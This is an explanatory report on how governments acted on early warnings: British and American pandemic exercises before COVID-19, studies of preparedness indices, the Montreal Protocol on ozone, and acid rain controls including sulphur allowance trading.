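Influenza topped the British government's list of civil emergencies from 2005 until COVID-19. When Matt Hancock became health secretary in 2018, officials told him that a flu pandemic had a 3 percent chance of starting in any year and could kill 750,000 people in a reasonable worst case. The government's risk assessments also included a new infectious disease other than flu, which killed 200 people in the 2019 edition's scenario. By June 2023 Britain had recorded more than 225,000 deaths involving COVID-19.

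The figure of 200 came from SARS. People with SARS generally became infectious only after they fell ill, so health workers could find and isolate them before they infected many others. British officials concluded that a new coronavirus would be deadly but easy to contain, and that only influenza could cause a pandemic. Hallett calls this a fundamental error and says that a large coronavirus outbreak was foreseeable after SARS and MERS. This supports Krakovna's point that lessons from SARS transferred badly. A warning shot, meaning a limited harmful event that shows a larger danger is real, can also mislead people about what the larger danger will look like. Swine flu is another example, because its mildness gave British governments what Hallett describes as a false sense of security.

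Britain prepared for flu rather than a coronavirus, but that explains only part of its failure. Planners assumed that nobody could stop a pandemic from spreading, so they prepared to treat the sick and bury the dead. They did not plan for mass testing, contact tracing or quarantine, which might have slowed a flu pandemic as well. Officials also wrote for years that a national plan for SARS existed. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry asked for the plan, never received it and doubts that anyone wrote it.

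Officials had some excuses. Katharine Hammond, who ran the responsible unit in the Cabinet Office, told the inquiry that the unit lacked the staff to work through many different pandemic scenarios. Hallett accepts that no country could have been fully ready for an unknown disease on this scale. But Britain was not ready for a severe flu pandemic either, as its largest exercise had shown.

### Cygnus and Alice

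Exercise Cygnus took place over three days in October 2016 and involved more than 950 people from government departments, health services, local emergency groups and prisons. It simulated the seventh week of a flu pandemic that would infect up to half the population and cause 200,000 to 400,000 extra deaths. Participants acted out four meetings of COBR, the government's crisis committee.

The exercise found that hospitals, social care and mortuaries could not expand enough to cope. Departments had planned separately, and few people understood what it would mean for half the country to fall ill. Hospitals intended to free beds by moving patients into social care, but social care would have needed a great deal of extra support to take them. The exercise concluded that Britain's plans and capabilities were not sufficient for a severe pandemic, and it listed 22 detailed lessons.

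A ministerial committee discussed pandemic flu in February 2017 and had officials set up a board to oversee the work. The committee never met again. The board did not meet for a year from November 2018, while the government moved staff to Operation Yellowhammer, its preparations for leaving the European Union without a deal. In June 2020, 14 of the 22 lessons were still incomplete.

The government did some of the work, including drafting an emergency law. Former ministers told the inquiry that Yellowhammer had helped, because the government hired about 15,000 extra staff and learned more about medical supply chains. Hallett notes that the programme would have missed its 2018 deadline even without Yellowhammer.

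Exercise Alice, held eight months before Cygnus, was smaller but more relevant to COVID-19. It simulated an outbreak of MERS in England that grew from three patients to 50 confirmed cases with 650 contacts. Participants asked how South Korea had handled its outbreak the year before, when it quarantined about 17,000 people. They agreed on twelve actions, including a test that laboratories could scale up, a paper on the South Korean experience, and a comparison of enforced quarantine with voluntary isolation.

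The health department never assigned the actions to anyone. It partly completed some of them, but did not produce the South Korean paper or the quarantine plan. The Local Government Association, which represents councils, did not learn of the exercise until 2022. No one in the department considered Alice and Cygnus together and asked how to slow a new disease that spread as widely as flu.

### Crimson Contagion

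The United States held its own pandemic rehearsal, Crimson Contagion, in August 2019. It involved 19 federal departments and agencies, 12 states and 87 hospitals, according to the US Department of Health and Human Services' *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise After-Action Report* (2020). In the scenario, tourists carried a new bird flu from China around the world. HuffPost reported that officials expected 110 million Americans to fall ill in this scenario. According to an online summary, *Crimson Contagion*, the draft report gave a toll of 7.7 million people hospitalized and 586,000 dead.

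The exercise exposed problems with authority, money and supplies. HHS was supposed to lead the response but had no way to assign tasks to other departments. It would have to ask Congress for more than $10 billion at once for vaccines and equipment, because the main disaster fund probably did not cover pandemics. The country could not make enough masks, needles, drugs or vaccines, and would be unable to import them in a pandemic because every other country would want them too. States did not know how to request supplies and could not understand why the federal government rejected some requests.

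HuffPost, citing *The New York Times*, reported that the Trump administration did little about many of these lessons. But it had very little time to act, and not enough to build a mask factory. The official who directed the exercise signed the introduction to the final report on 9 December 2019, three weeks before the world heard about the outbreak in Wuhan.

The stronger criticism concerns earlier years. HHS had designed the exercise because its responses to swine flu, Ebola and Zika had revealed weaknesses. The majority report of the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee (2022) found that officials and experts had warned for decades about poor planning. Federal agencies did have joint plans for biological emergencies, according to GAO's *Biodefense* (2021), a review by Congress's auditors. But the plans that HHS tested did not set out how the government should organise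 itself when HHS was in charge. Some of this would have been easy to fix. President Trump applied the disaster law to COVID-19 in March 2020 anyway, so Washington could have settled the legal doubt about the disaster fund years before.

### Research that paid off

Vaccine research was more useful than the plans. In 2005 Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman of the University of Pennsylvania discovered how to alter mRNA, the molecule that carries a cell's instructions for making proteins, so that it caused much less inflammation when injected. Work on SARS and MERS showed that the best target for a vaccine was the spike protein on the surface of coronaviruses. In 2017 American scientists published a way to lock the MERS spike into the shape it has before the virus enters a cell, which produces a stronger immune response. The Moderna and Pfizer-BioNTech COVID-19 vaccines used these discoveries,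 which helped developers move unusually fast.

Only part of this work was a response to pandemic warnings. The spike research was, because government scientists were looking for a vaccine against MERS. But Karikó had spent years hoping to use mRNA to treat other illnesses, and BioNTech worked mainly on cancer. As with solar power, work done for several different goals turned out to be vital for another.

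Ebola led to a more deliberate effort. In 2017 Norway, Germany, Japan, India, two foundations and the World Economic Forum founded the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which pays for vaccines against diseases that might cause epidemics but offer companies little profit. It chose MERS as one of its first targets and had raised $750 million by June 2019.

Other projects stalled when the fear faded. A group in Texas had developed a SARS vaccine by 2016 but could not find money to test it on people. In 2019 the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board judged that scientists had made very little progress on vaccines and drugs for respiratory diseases other than flu. That was true of finished products, but the board underestimated how close laboratories were to producing them.

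### South Korea and Taiwan

South Korea handled MERS badly in 2015. The outbreak, the largest outside the Middle East, infected 186 people and killed 38. Afterwards the government added isolation beds and built a network of public and private laboratories that could quickly increase testing. It also changed the law so that regulators could approve new tests in an emergency. South Korea contained MERS when it returned in 2018.

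After its SARS outbreak, Taiwan created a central command for epidemics in 2004. On 31 December 2019, its officials began inspecting passengers on flights from Wuhan. Taiwan then restricted travel early, traced people who might have been exposed and made them quarantine.

By the end of 2020, South Korea had recorded about 18 COVID-19 deaths per million people and Britain about 1,100. Taiwan had recorded seven deaths in total. Hallett says the governments differed in attitude as well as equipment, with officials in East Asia believing they could stop a virus from spreading and British officials having planned on the assumption that they could not.

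South Korea and Taiwan do not prove that a bad outbreak leads a country to prepare. After SARS killed 44 people in Canada, the country set up a new public health agency. But in 2019 it threw away about two million expired masks from its emergency stockpile, and by the end of 2020 it had recorded about 400 COVID-19 deaths per million people. Australia and New Zealand, which SARS had barely touched, had far fewer deaths than Canada. Australia, New Zealand and Taiwan have no land borders, and South Korea's only one is with North Korea, so all four could close their borders easily. Preparation probably made a large difference in South Korea and Taiwan, but their geography makes it hard to tell how large.

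### Did the best-prepared countries do better?

In October 2019 the Nuclear Threat Initiative, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and the Economist Intelligence Unit published the Global Health Security Index. It used 140 questions to score 195 countries on their ability to prevent, detect and respond to epidemics. The United States came first with 83.5 out of 100, while the average was 40.2. Critics soon pointed out that the United States also had one of the largest COVID-19 death tolls.

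Haider, Yavlinsky and colleagues (2020), in *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score for health*, compared the scores with deaths up to July 2020. Countries with higher scores tended to have slightly more deaths per million (a correlation of 0.31), but the index did not predict deaths once the analysis allowed for other factors. The share of people over 65 did predict deaths, and each additional percentage point was associated with a death rate about 10 percent higher.

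Such comparisons have two problems. First, rich countries score well on the index but also have older populations, and COVID-19 is much more dangerous to old people. Second, countries with weak health systems miss many deaths, which makes them look more successful than they were. *Analyzing the GHSI puzzle of whether highly developed countries fared worse in COVID-19* examined deaths missing from official counts in the first wave, and singled out the part of the index that measures detection as a factor.

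Later studies tried to correct for both problems. *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* made the corrections one at a time, holding national income constant. Using reported deaths, it found no clear benefit from a better score 300 days after a country's first case. After corrections for missing deaths and age, each 10 percent increase in the score was associated with about 10 percent fewer deaths, with an uncertainty range of zero to almost 20 percent. The apparent benefit was larger in the first 100 days, at about 16 percent.

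Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues (2022), in *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19*, made similar corrections for 177 countries but reached a different conclusion. Over 21 months, they found no meaningful link between preparedness scores and either infections or the share of infected people who died. Higher trust was more closely linked to fewer infections. If these links were causal, raising people's trust in one another to at least the Danish level everywhere would have prevented about 40 percent of infections, and doing the same for trust in government would have prevented about 13 percent.

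The relationship between preparedness scores and deaths also depends on the period and countries studied. Among the larger EU countries and Britain, Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, found that higher scores were associated with more deaths early in the pandemic, had no association with deaths by the end of 2020, and were associated with fewer deaths by July 2021. Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic*, measured excess deaths, meaning all deaths above the normal level, in 59 countries to avoid relying on official COVID-19 counts. Higher scores were associated with fewer excess deaths in 2020 and 2021, but the association mostly disappeared when they analysed rich countries and emerging economies separately. They also used scores from the 2021 edition of the index, which was compiled after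 the pandemic had begun.

The early claim that preparedness was useless, or even harmful, came largely from poor data. The corrected studies are consistent with a modest benefit, but part of it may reflect wealth. None of them tests the value of preparation itself, because the index measures what a country has rather than what its leaders do with it. A country can have excellent laboratories and still be slow to test people, as the United States was in February 2020.

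### The price of preparing

The Global Preparedness Monitoring Board reported that most countries would need to spend one or two dollars per person a year to reach an acceptable level of preparedness, which comes to roughly $8 to 15 billion a year worldwide. It cited World Bank estimates that a flu pandemic as severe as the one in 1918 would cost about $3 trillion, and a moderate one a little under half as much.

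The twentieth century had one severe flu pandemic and two moderate ones. Based on the World Bank's estimates for severe and moderate pandemics, a century like that would cost roughly $5.8 trillion, or $58 billion a year, without counting the value of the lives lost. Preparedness would therefore pay for itself if it prevented between a seventh and a quarter of the economic damage. South Korea's experience suggests that good preparation can prevent at least that much, though the United States had a great deal of capacity and still suffered heavily.

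COVID-19 cost more than forecast. In January 2022, the International Monetary Fund expected it to cost the world $13.8 trillion in lost output by the end of 2024, enough to fund preparedness at $15 billion a year for about 900 years.

Spending on preparedness was low, partly because voters seldom reward prevention. Foreign aid for pandemic preparedness was about $374 million in 2019, less than 1 percent of all health aid. The World Bank had created an insurance scheme to send poor countries money early in an outbreak, but its conditions for payment were so strict that it did not work. Funding was easier to get once people were frightened. Congress approved $5.4 billion for Ebola in 2014, and some of it went to the office that later ran Crimson Contagion, according to Pulse Uganda's *Before virus outbreak, a cascade of warnings went unheeded*. The WHO's emergency fund, for which the board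 wanted $100 million a year, was empty in September 2019.

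## Why did governments act on the ozone warning?

Scientists first warned in 1974 that common industrial chemicals could destroy the ozone layer. Governments agreed in 1987 to halve the use of the main ones and in 1990 to phase them out, and the layer is now slowly recovering. They signed the 1987 agreement before anyone had proved what was causing the ozone hole. It helped that the United States had much to gain from a treaty at little cost, that few companies made the chemicals, and that countries outside the treaty lost trade. Critics say these advantages made the ozone problem so easy that it offers few lessons for harder ones.

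### The warning of 1974

Ozone is a form of oxygen with three atoms per molecule instead of two. A layer of it 15 to 30 kilometres up absorbs ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer and cataracts. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are synthetic gases that replaced toxic and flammable coolants in refrigerators. By the 1970s their largest use was as propellants in spray cans.

In June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland explained in the journal *Nature* how these gases could damage the ozone layer.

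1. CFCs hardly react with anything near the ground, and rain does not wash them out, so they drift upwards for years.
2. High in the atmosphere, ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees chlorine atoms.
3. A chlorine atom takes one oxygen atom from an ozone molecule, leaving ordinary oxygen.
4. The chlorine then loses that oxygen atom to another one drifting free, and can attack more ozone.

A single chlorine atom can destroy about 100,000 ozone molecules because it survives each reaction cycle. Some CFCs last a century or more, so the damage would continue long after factories stopped making them.

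Nobody had yet measured any loss of ozone, so concern rested on laboratory chemistry and a 1971 estimate that losing 1 percent of the layer would cause 7,000 extra skin cancers a year. *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007), by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, describes the industry's campaign against the theory. An executive of DuPont, the world's largest CFC producer, told senators that the theory was "purely speculative".

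American consumers cut their demand for spray cans by more than half. Sunstein points out that skin cancer is easy to picture and that giving up spray cans is no great hardship. In 1977 Congress let the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) regulate any substance that "may reasonably be anticipated" to harm the ozone layer and so endanger health, so the agency did not have to wait for proof. In 1978, four years after the warning and before any harm was visible, the EPA banned CFCs in all but essential sprays, and American production of CFC aerosols fell by nearly 95 percent. The country had been using almost half of the world's CFCs.

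### Seven slow years

The American ban did not lead to a treaty. European governments relied mostly on voluntary codes and a 1980 cap on factory capacity that was too high to constrain anyone. Britain earned a lot from exporting CFCs, and its government listened closely to Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI), one of the largest producers. Europe soon overtook the United States as the main source of emissions.

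The scientific case also seemed to weaken. In 1979 the US National Academy of Sciences estimated that continued emissions would eventually destroy about 16 percent of the ozone layer. By 1984, better measurements of the chemical reactions had lowered its estimate to 2 to 4 percent. In 1982 members of the American delegation to the international talks said they would not have banned aerosols if they had known in 1977 what they had since learned.

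From 1983 the United States asked other countries to copy its aerosol ban, while the Europeans proposed a cap like their own. Neither side's proposal would have cost it anything. In March 1985 they settled for the Vienna Convention, which committed its members to cooperate on research but set no limits on CFCs. Up to this point the story resembles that of the 1992 climate convention.

### Signing before the proof

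In May 1985 Joe Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported that spring ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen by about 40 percent since the late 1950s. No model had predicted anything like it. The "hole" fascinated the public and, in Sunstein's account, transformed the politics of the negotiations.

Scientists at first disagreed about what caused the Antarctic ozone hole. Some researchers blamed chlorine from CFCs, but others thought that winds were lifting ozone-poor air from below, or that a peak in solar activity had produced nitrogen compounds that destroy ozone. Richard Benedick, who led the American delegation in the Montreal Protocol negotiations, later wrote that the negotiators deliberately left the hole out of their discussions because nobody could explain it. They relied instead on forecasts of gradual ozone loss, including those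 in a large 1986 review by NASA and the World Meteorological Organization.

Governments signed the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987. That same month, research aircraft were flying from southern Chile through the Antarctic ozone hole. Their measurements came out two weeks after the signing and strongly implicated chlorine. In March 1988 NASA's Ozone Trends Panel named CFCs as the main cause of the hole and reported that ozone was also declining over the Northern Hemisphere.

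The protocol required industrialised countries to halve their CFC use by 1998 and to freeze their use of halons, related chemicals used in fire extinguishers, from 1992. The United States had wanted a 95 percent cut and the Europeans a freeze. In London in 1990, with the cause now established, governments agreed to end CFC production by 2000. Two years later, in Copenhagen, they brought the deadline for industrialised countries forward to 1996.

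| | Ozone layer | Years after 1974 |
|---|---|---|
| First credible warning | Molina and Rowland, 1974 | 0 |
| First binding measure | Montreal Protocol, 1987 (in force 1989) | 13 (15) |
| First adequate measure | London amendments, 1990 | 16 |
| Peak of the cause | Ozone-destroying chemicals over Antarctica, about 2000 | 26 |

Like the table for climate change, this one includes only international measures, so it leaves out the American ban of 1978. One could also argue that the first adequate measure came in 1992, because the London agreement set no binding limits on HCFCs, weaker ozone-destroying gases that companies were adopting as temporary substitutes.

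Even this response came too late to prevent the ozone hole, which had been opening every spring since about 1980. But governments acted on the warning in time to prevent a severe loss of ozone over the whole planet.

### What the United States stood to gain

With most international environmental problems, countries are tempted to free-ride because each pays the full cost of its own cuts but gets only part of the benefit. In *Environment and Statecraft*, the economist Scott Barrett used EPA figures from the 1980s to show that ozone was an exception, and Sunstein built on his analysis. The figures below are for the United States only, in billions of 1985 dollars.

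| | All countries carry out the protocol | The United States carries it out alone |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits | 3,575 | 1,373 |
| Costs | 21 | 21 |
| Net benefits | 3,554 | 1,352 |

Nearly all of the benefit of limiting CFCs came from preventing skin cancer. The EPA expected ozone loss to cause more than five million skin cancer deaths among Americans by 2165 if nobody limited CFCs. The benefits to the United States of acting alone would have been 65 times the costs, so it had reason to act even if every other country refused.

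The United States had an even stronger reason to get other countries to act. EPA expected the ozone layer to shrink by half by 2100 without any controls, by 49 percent if only the United States acted, and by 1.2 percent if everyone did. American cuts alone would mainly have postponed the loss, because other countries' emissions were growing. Their participation was worth another $2.2 trillion to the United States and added nothing to its costs.

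The comparison leaves out the case in which a country has the most reason to free-ride, when every other country has already cut emissions. Even then, American cuts costing $21 billion would have been worth making if they had secured 1 percent of the total benefit. They would almost certainly have secured more, because the United States made over a quarter of the world's CFCs.

The benefit figures are open to question because they depend on forecasts to 2165 and a low discount rate. A rough global estimate, based on a 1997 Canadian study, is only about $900 billion in net benefits up to 2060. This hardly matters for the American decision, because acting alone would still have been worthwhile even if EPA had exaggerated the benefits fiftyfold.

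These calculations also influenced the decision at the time. In 1987 the White House budget office resisted deep cuts, and Interior Secretary Donald Hodel reportedly suggested that people wear hats and sunglasses instead. Benedick recalled that a study by President Reagan's Council of Economic Advisers broke the deadlock. The council found that the value of preventing skin cancer deaths far exceeded the cost of controls, even by industry's estimate. The Senate had already voted 80 to 2 for strong action.

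National gain explains only part of what governments did. Britons burn in the sun as easily as Americans do, yet their government opposed deep cuts throughout the negotiations. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Sunstein and the Political Economy of Climate Policy* objects that a country's total costs and benefits are a poor guide to what its politicians will do. The lawyer Daniel Magraw (2008), in *The Worst of Times, or "It Wouldn't Be Cool"*, also challenged Sunstein's reliance on cost-benefit analysis. Britain's behaviour supports both criticisms, because one company's potential losses counted for more with the government than a benefit spread across the whole population. The United States could act on its national interest partly because its largest producer had stopped objecting.

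### Why DuPont changed its mind

DuPont made about a quarter of the world's CFCs. In 1986 it came out in favour of an international limit on emissions, but still said that CFCs posed no imminent danger. Sunstein says DuPont's reasons remain unclear, but several are plausible.

CFCs were not especially profitable and brought in only about 2 percent of DuPont's sales, while a reputation for causing cancer could have hurt the rest of its business. The company had also made progress on substitutes, though it had stopped most of that research around 1980 because it saw no market for a more expensive product. Europeans nevertheless suspected that American firms had already developed substitutes in secret and wanted a treaty in order to sell them. In 1986 DuPont announced that it could have substitutes ready in about five years if regulation created the demand.

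The threat of American regulation probably also mattered. In 1984 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, sued EPA for failing to follow up the aerosol ban, and the settlement required the agency to decide by 1987 whether further controls were necessary. American producers therefore might face limits that ICI and other foreign competitors would escape unless a treaty imposed the same limits on them. DuPont warned that if too few countries joined, production would move to those that had not.

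Early in March 1988, DuPont's chairman told three senators that the evidence did not justify dramatic cuts in CFCs. The Ozone Trends Panel reported less than two weeks later, and within days DuPont promised to stop making CFCs altogether. ICI also came to see substitutes as a business opportunity, and by 1990 the European Community was pressing for a full phase-out.

### How the treaty held together

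The Montreal Protocol banned its members from buying CFCs from countries that had not joined, and later from selling CFCs to those countries or importing products from them that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators. Barrett gives these trade limits more weight than Sunstein does. The limits kept factories from moving abroad to escape the rules, and they strengthened the incentive to join as membership grew. Countries outside the treaty still benefited from the protection of the ozone layer, but they had fewer and fewer places to buy CFCs or sell their refrigerators.

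Poorer countries needed a different incentive. India and China pointed out that countries with less than a quarter of the world's people had used more than 90 percent of its CFCs. Skin cancer was also a smaller threat to populations with darker skin. The protocol gave developing countries ten extra years to comply, and in London the richer countries set up the Multilateral Fund to pay for their switch to other chemicals. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. In November 2026 governments gave the fund $695 million for the next three years, according to the Ozone Secretariat, the UN office that administers the treaty. Nearly half of that is left over from earlier years.

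The negotiators also made the Montreal Protocol easy to strengthen. Members can vote by a two-thirds majority to tighten the limits on a chemical the protocol already covers, and the new limits bind everyone without another ratification. Adding a new chemical does require ratification. Climate conferences, by contrast, need consensus. The first version of the protocol would not have saved the ozone layer, since a 50 percent cut still left chlorine building up in the atmosphere. The protocol worked because governments could revise it quickly once the science improved.

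### The world avoided

To estimate what these controls prevented, Newman, Oman and colleagues (2009), in *What would have happened to the ozone layer*, simulated a world in which nobody regulated CFCs and production grew by 3 percent a year. The simulated world lost 17 percent of its ozone by 2020 and about two thirds by 2065. The Antarctic hole lasted all year, and a similar one formed over the Arctic. In a city such as Washington, the summer sun could burn skin in five minutes, and DNA-damaging ultraviolet radiation was 650 percent stronger.

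That shows how great the danger was, but it overstates what the treaty achieved. Even without a treaty, people would have restricted spray cans and refrigerants as skin cancer soared over the decades, and the United States had begun such restrictions in 1978. The economists James Murdoch and Todd Sandler found in 1997 that many countries had cut their CFC use before the protocol took effect, and by more than it required. They interpreted this as countries doing what already suited them. Sunstein replies that these countries may have cut early because they saw the treaty coming, and that they learned from the negotiations about dangers and substitutes they might otherwise have ignored. Without a treaty, controls would probably have come later and in fewer countries. Because the gases last up to a century, that delay would have done lasting damage.

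Countries have phased out 99.5 percent of ozone-depleting substances, according to the Ozone Secretariat. WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* reports that the 2022 UN assessment, the latest published in full, projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. The harm in the Antarctic would therefore continue for about 76 years after the first adequate measure.

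It is hard to judge this recovery from a single year because the weather also affects the size of the hole. In 2025 the hole was the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992, according to WMO (2026). In 2026 it was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring, because unusually strong winds around Antarctica kept the air there cold. The American agency NOAA (2026), which measures the hole with NASA, estimates that it would have been roughly 10 to 20 percent larger if the air had contained as much chlorine and bromine as in 2000.

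### Cheating and a loophole

In 2018 Stephen Montzka of NOAA and colleagues reported that emissions of CFC-11, a gas used to make insulating foam, had risen by about a quarter since 2012. Countries had reported almost no production since 2006, so somebody was making it illegally. A year later Matthew Rigby of the University of Bristol and colleagues used air samples from stations in South Korea and Japan to trace 40 to 60 percent of the increase to eastern China, mainly Shandong and Hebei provinces. The Chinese government cracked down on producers, and by 2019 global emissions had fallen back to about their earlier level.

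The violation lasted several years, but monitoring stations detected it and the violators mostly stopped. Detection depended partly on luck, because the stations happened to be downwind. Large parts of the world still have no such stations. At their November 2026 meeting, the treaty's members failed to agree on arrangements for new ones or on measures against illegal trade.

A legal source of emissions may do more harm. The protocol exempts ozone-depleting substances that factories use as ingredients for other chemicals, because its drafters expected very little to escape and thought this use would decline. *Repair delayed* (Down To Earth, 2026) describes a study which found that this use grew by 163 percent between 2000 and 2024, and that about 3.6 percent of the material leaks, rather than the assumed 0.5 percent. The study estimates that these leaks could delay the recovery of the ozone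 layer outside the polar regions by six to eleven years.

### Was ozone simply an easy problem?

In a discussion Tom Dlal started on the Effective Altruism Forum, one commenter described the Montreal Protocol as "an example of an exceptionally easy problem to solve", because a concentrated industry made CFCs in very few plants and replacing them was simple. On this view, the protocol is weak evidence about dangers that lack these features.

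Limiting CFCs looked difficult in 1980. When EPA proposed to cap American CFC production that October, producers and their customers formed a lobby, the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, and the Reagan administration let the plan drop. European companies predicted the loss of tens of thousands of jobs. American industry later put the value of equipment that depended on CFCs at $135 billion. Replacing CFCs in spray cans had been simple, but nobody was selling a good replacement for those in refrigerators, car air conditioners or foam, and DuPont had just stopped looking for one.

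Cutting CFCs became easier partly because governments had begun to restrict them. The aerosol ban left American producers with a smaller business to defend, and the prospect of further limits revived the search for substitutes. Electronics companies had insisted that they needed CFCs to clean circuit boards. Once they faced a deadline, many found that they could use water, or change the soldering so that the boards needed no cleaning. The protocol cost less than the EPA had forecast. Solar power similarly became cheap only after governments had created a market for it.

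Governments also had advantages that policy did not create. CFCs were a minor product even for the company that sold most of them, and the same companies could profit from the replacements. The harm threatened voters in the countries that had to act first. EPA's cost estimate was already low, at $21 billion, before the treaty took effect, and governments have never been able to end fossil fuel use for anything near that price. The ozone case shows that governments can act on a forecast despite industry opposition and unfinished science, but they did not have to give up anything they greatly valued.

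## How were acid rain, leaded petrol and asteroids handled?

Governments in Europe and North America removed most of the pollution that caused acid rain, but took about two decades after the first prominent warning to pass strong laws. The United States let oil companies put lead in petrol for half a century after scientists objected, and the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars stopped only in 2021. Astronomers have found nearly all the asteroids big enough to cause a global disaster, but fewer than half of those that could devastate a region. In the table, the figures in brackets are years after the warning.

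| | Acid rain | Leaded petrol (United States) | Asteroids |
|---|---|---|---|
| First credible warning | Odén's article, 1967 | Henderson's speech, 1925 | Spaceguard report, 1992 |
| First binding measure | Helsinki protocol, 1985 (18) | Limits on lead, 1973 (48) | Survey law, 2005 (13) |
| First adequate measure | US law, 1990 (23); Oslo protocol, 1994 (27) | Cut of about 90 percent, 1985 (60) | Large objects: NASA survey, 1998 (6). Smaller ones: none completed |
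| Peak of the cause | European sulphur emissions, 1980s | Lead in petrol, about 1970 | None, since the natural hazard is roughly constant |

### Acid rain

Coal and oil contain sulphur, which turns into sulphur dioxide when they burn and then into sulphuric acid in the air. Rain can bring the acid down hundreds of kilometres away. Chalky soils neutralise it, but the thin soils of Scandinavia and the north-eastern United States cannot. The acid releases aluminium from these thin soils, and the aluminium poisons fish and damages tree roots.

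The English chemist Robert Angus Smith described acid rain in the nineteenth century, and the ecologist Eville Gorham worked out many of its effects between 1955 and 1963, but few people paid attention to either. In October 1967 the Swedish scientist Svante Odén published a newspaper article that called acid rain "chemical warfare" among the nations of Europe. Odén could show that rain was becoming more acidic because a colleague had started collecting rainwater in 1947 to learn how much it fertilised crops (Grennfelt, Engleryd and colleagues, 2019, *Acid rain and air pollution*).

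Sweden took the matter to the OECD, a group of industrialised countries, within weeks. Most delegates thought sulphur dioxide was a local problem that taller chimneys would solve. The Swedish delegate changed their minds by pointing out that fallout from Chinese nuclear tests had crossed continents. Taller chimneys made acid rain worse. American power companies built more than 400 tall chimneys to meet local air standards, which sent the sulphur far downwind (Schmalensee and Stavins, *The SO2 Allowance Trading System*, 2012).

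Eleven countries then measured how sulphur moved across Western Europe. Their results, published in 1977, included "blame matrices", which estimated how much of each country's pollution fell on each of the others. In 1979 governments on both sides of the Cold War signed the Geneva convention on long-range air pollution, but it set no limits on emissions. The Helsinki protocol of 1985 set the first limits, committing its members to cut sulphur emissions by 30 percent between 1980 and 1993. Britain and the United States did not sign. The Oslo protocol of 1994 gave each country its own limit, based partly on how much acid the affected soils and lakes could absorb.

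European sulphur dioxide emissions have fallen by 80 percent or more since their peak, but not all of the decline was due to the treaties. West Germany acted quickly in the 1980s because people feared for its forests. Grennfelt and colleagues say the press often exaggerated this danger, and researchers could not establish that acid rain alone was harming the trees. Several communist governments signed the 1985 protocol and did little. Their emissions fell substantially only when their industries collapsed around 1990, which later helped them meet their Kyoto targets.

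### How sulphur trading works

In the 1980s members of the US Congress proposed more than seventy bills on acid rain. One would have made the fifty dirtiest power plants install scrubbers, which remove sulphur dioxide from chimney gases. The law that passed in 1990, by 89 votes to 11 in the Senate, let plants choose how to cut their emissions. It capped power plants' total sulphur dioxide emissions at 8.95 million tons a year, about half the 1980 level. The government gave plants free allowances, each permitting one ton of emissions, which they could sell or save. Every plant had to measure its emissions continuously and pay a $2,000 fine for each ton not covered by an allowance.

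Suppose two plants each emit 10,000 tons of sulphur dioxide and the government wants to halve the total. It gives each plant 5,000 allowances. Plant A can avoid up to 8,000 tons by switching to cleaner coal, which costs $100 a ton avoided. Plant B needs a scrubber, which costs $500 a ton avoided.

| | Plant A | Plant B | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without trading: tons cut | 5,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
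| Without trading: cost | $0.5 million | $2.5 million | $3.0 million |
| With trading: tons cut | 8,000 | 2,000 | 10,000 |
| With trading: cost of cuts | $0.8 million | $1.0 million | $1.8 million |
| Sale of 3,000 allowances at $300 | receives $0.9 million | pays $0.9 million | 0 |
| With trading: final cost | gains $0.1 million | $1.9 million | $1.8 million |

Both plants end up $0.6 million better off, and the air is just as clean. Any other price between $100 and $500 would also leave both better off but would divide the savings differently. The government does not need to know what cuts cost at each plant, because the owners have a reason to find out.

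The programme began in 1995 with the 263 dirtiest generating units and expanded to about 3,200 in 2000. Emissions fell from 15.9 million tons in 1990 to 10.2 million in 2004, even though the plants produced 25 percent more electricity from coal. Emissions dropped below the cap in 2007, and almost every plant complied. Sulphate falling in rain and snow over the eastern United States declined by 73 percent between 2000–2002 and 2020–2022, according to EPA's *Power Sector Programs Progress Report Fact Sheet* (2024).

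Trading did not last. In 2008 a court struck down a plan to tighten the cap, and the rules that followed restricted trading between states. By 2012 an allowance sold for 56 cents. Emissions kept falling as other regulations tightened and cheap gas displaced coal. In 2024 they were 96 percent below the 1990 level, according to ERM's *Benchmarking Air Emissions of the 100 Largest Electric Power Producers* (2025). They then rose by 18 percent in 2025, to 705,000 tons, as the Trump administration promoted coal, according to E&E News' *Air pollution spikes as Trump doubles down on coal power*. This increase reversed less than 1 percent of the reduction since 1990.

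### Forecast and actual costs

Before the law passed, power companies predicted that allowances would cost $1,000 to $1,500 each, and EPA predicted $750. The price stayed below $250 until 2003, according to the Committee on Energy and Commerce's *Industry Claims about the Costs of the Clean Air Act* (2009). In 1997 the head of EPA compared the industry's figure of $1,500 with a price below $100, which made the forecast look fifteen times too high.

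Burtraw (1998), in *Cost Savings, Market Performance, and Economic Benefits*, explains why that comparison is wrong. The forecasts were of costs around 2010, when plants were expected to have used up their saved allowances. A company buying an allowance in 1997 to use in 2010 would pay about a third of its expected 2010 value, because it could otherwise earn 13 years' interest on the money. On a fair comparison, Burtraw found, the programme would cost a little over half of what legislators were led to expect in 1990.

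The National Acid Precipitation Assessment Program (NAPAP), the federal research programme on acid rain, suggests a bigger gap between forecast and later estimates of cost. NAPAP puts EPA's 1990 forecast at about $6 billion a year and later estimates at $1 to 2 billion. But Burtraw gives the 1990 forecast as a range of $1.9 to 5.5 billion in 1995 dollars, so the $6 billion appears to be the top of that range after inflation. Costs did come in low, but EPA was not as far off as the $6 billion figure implies.

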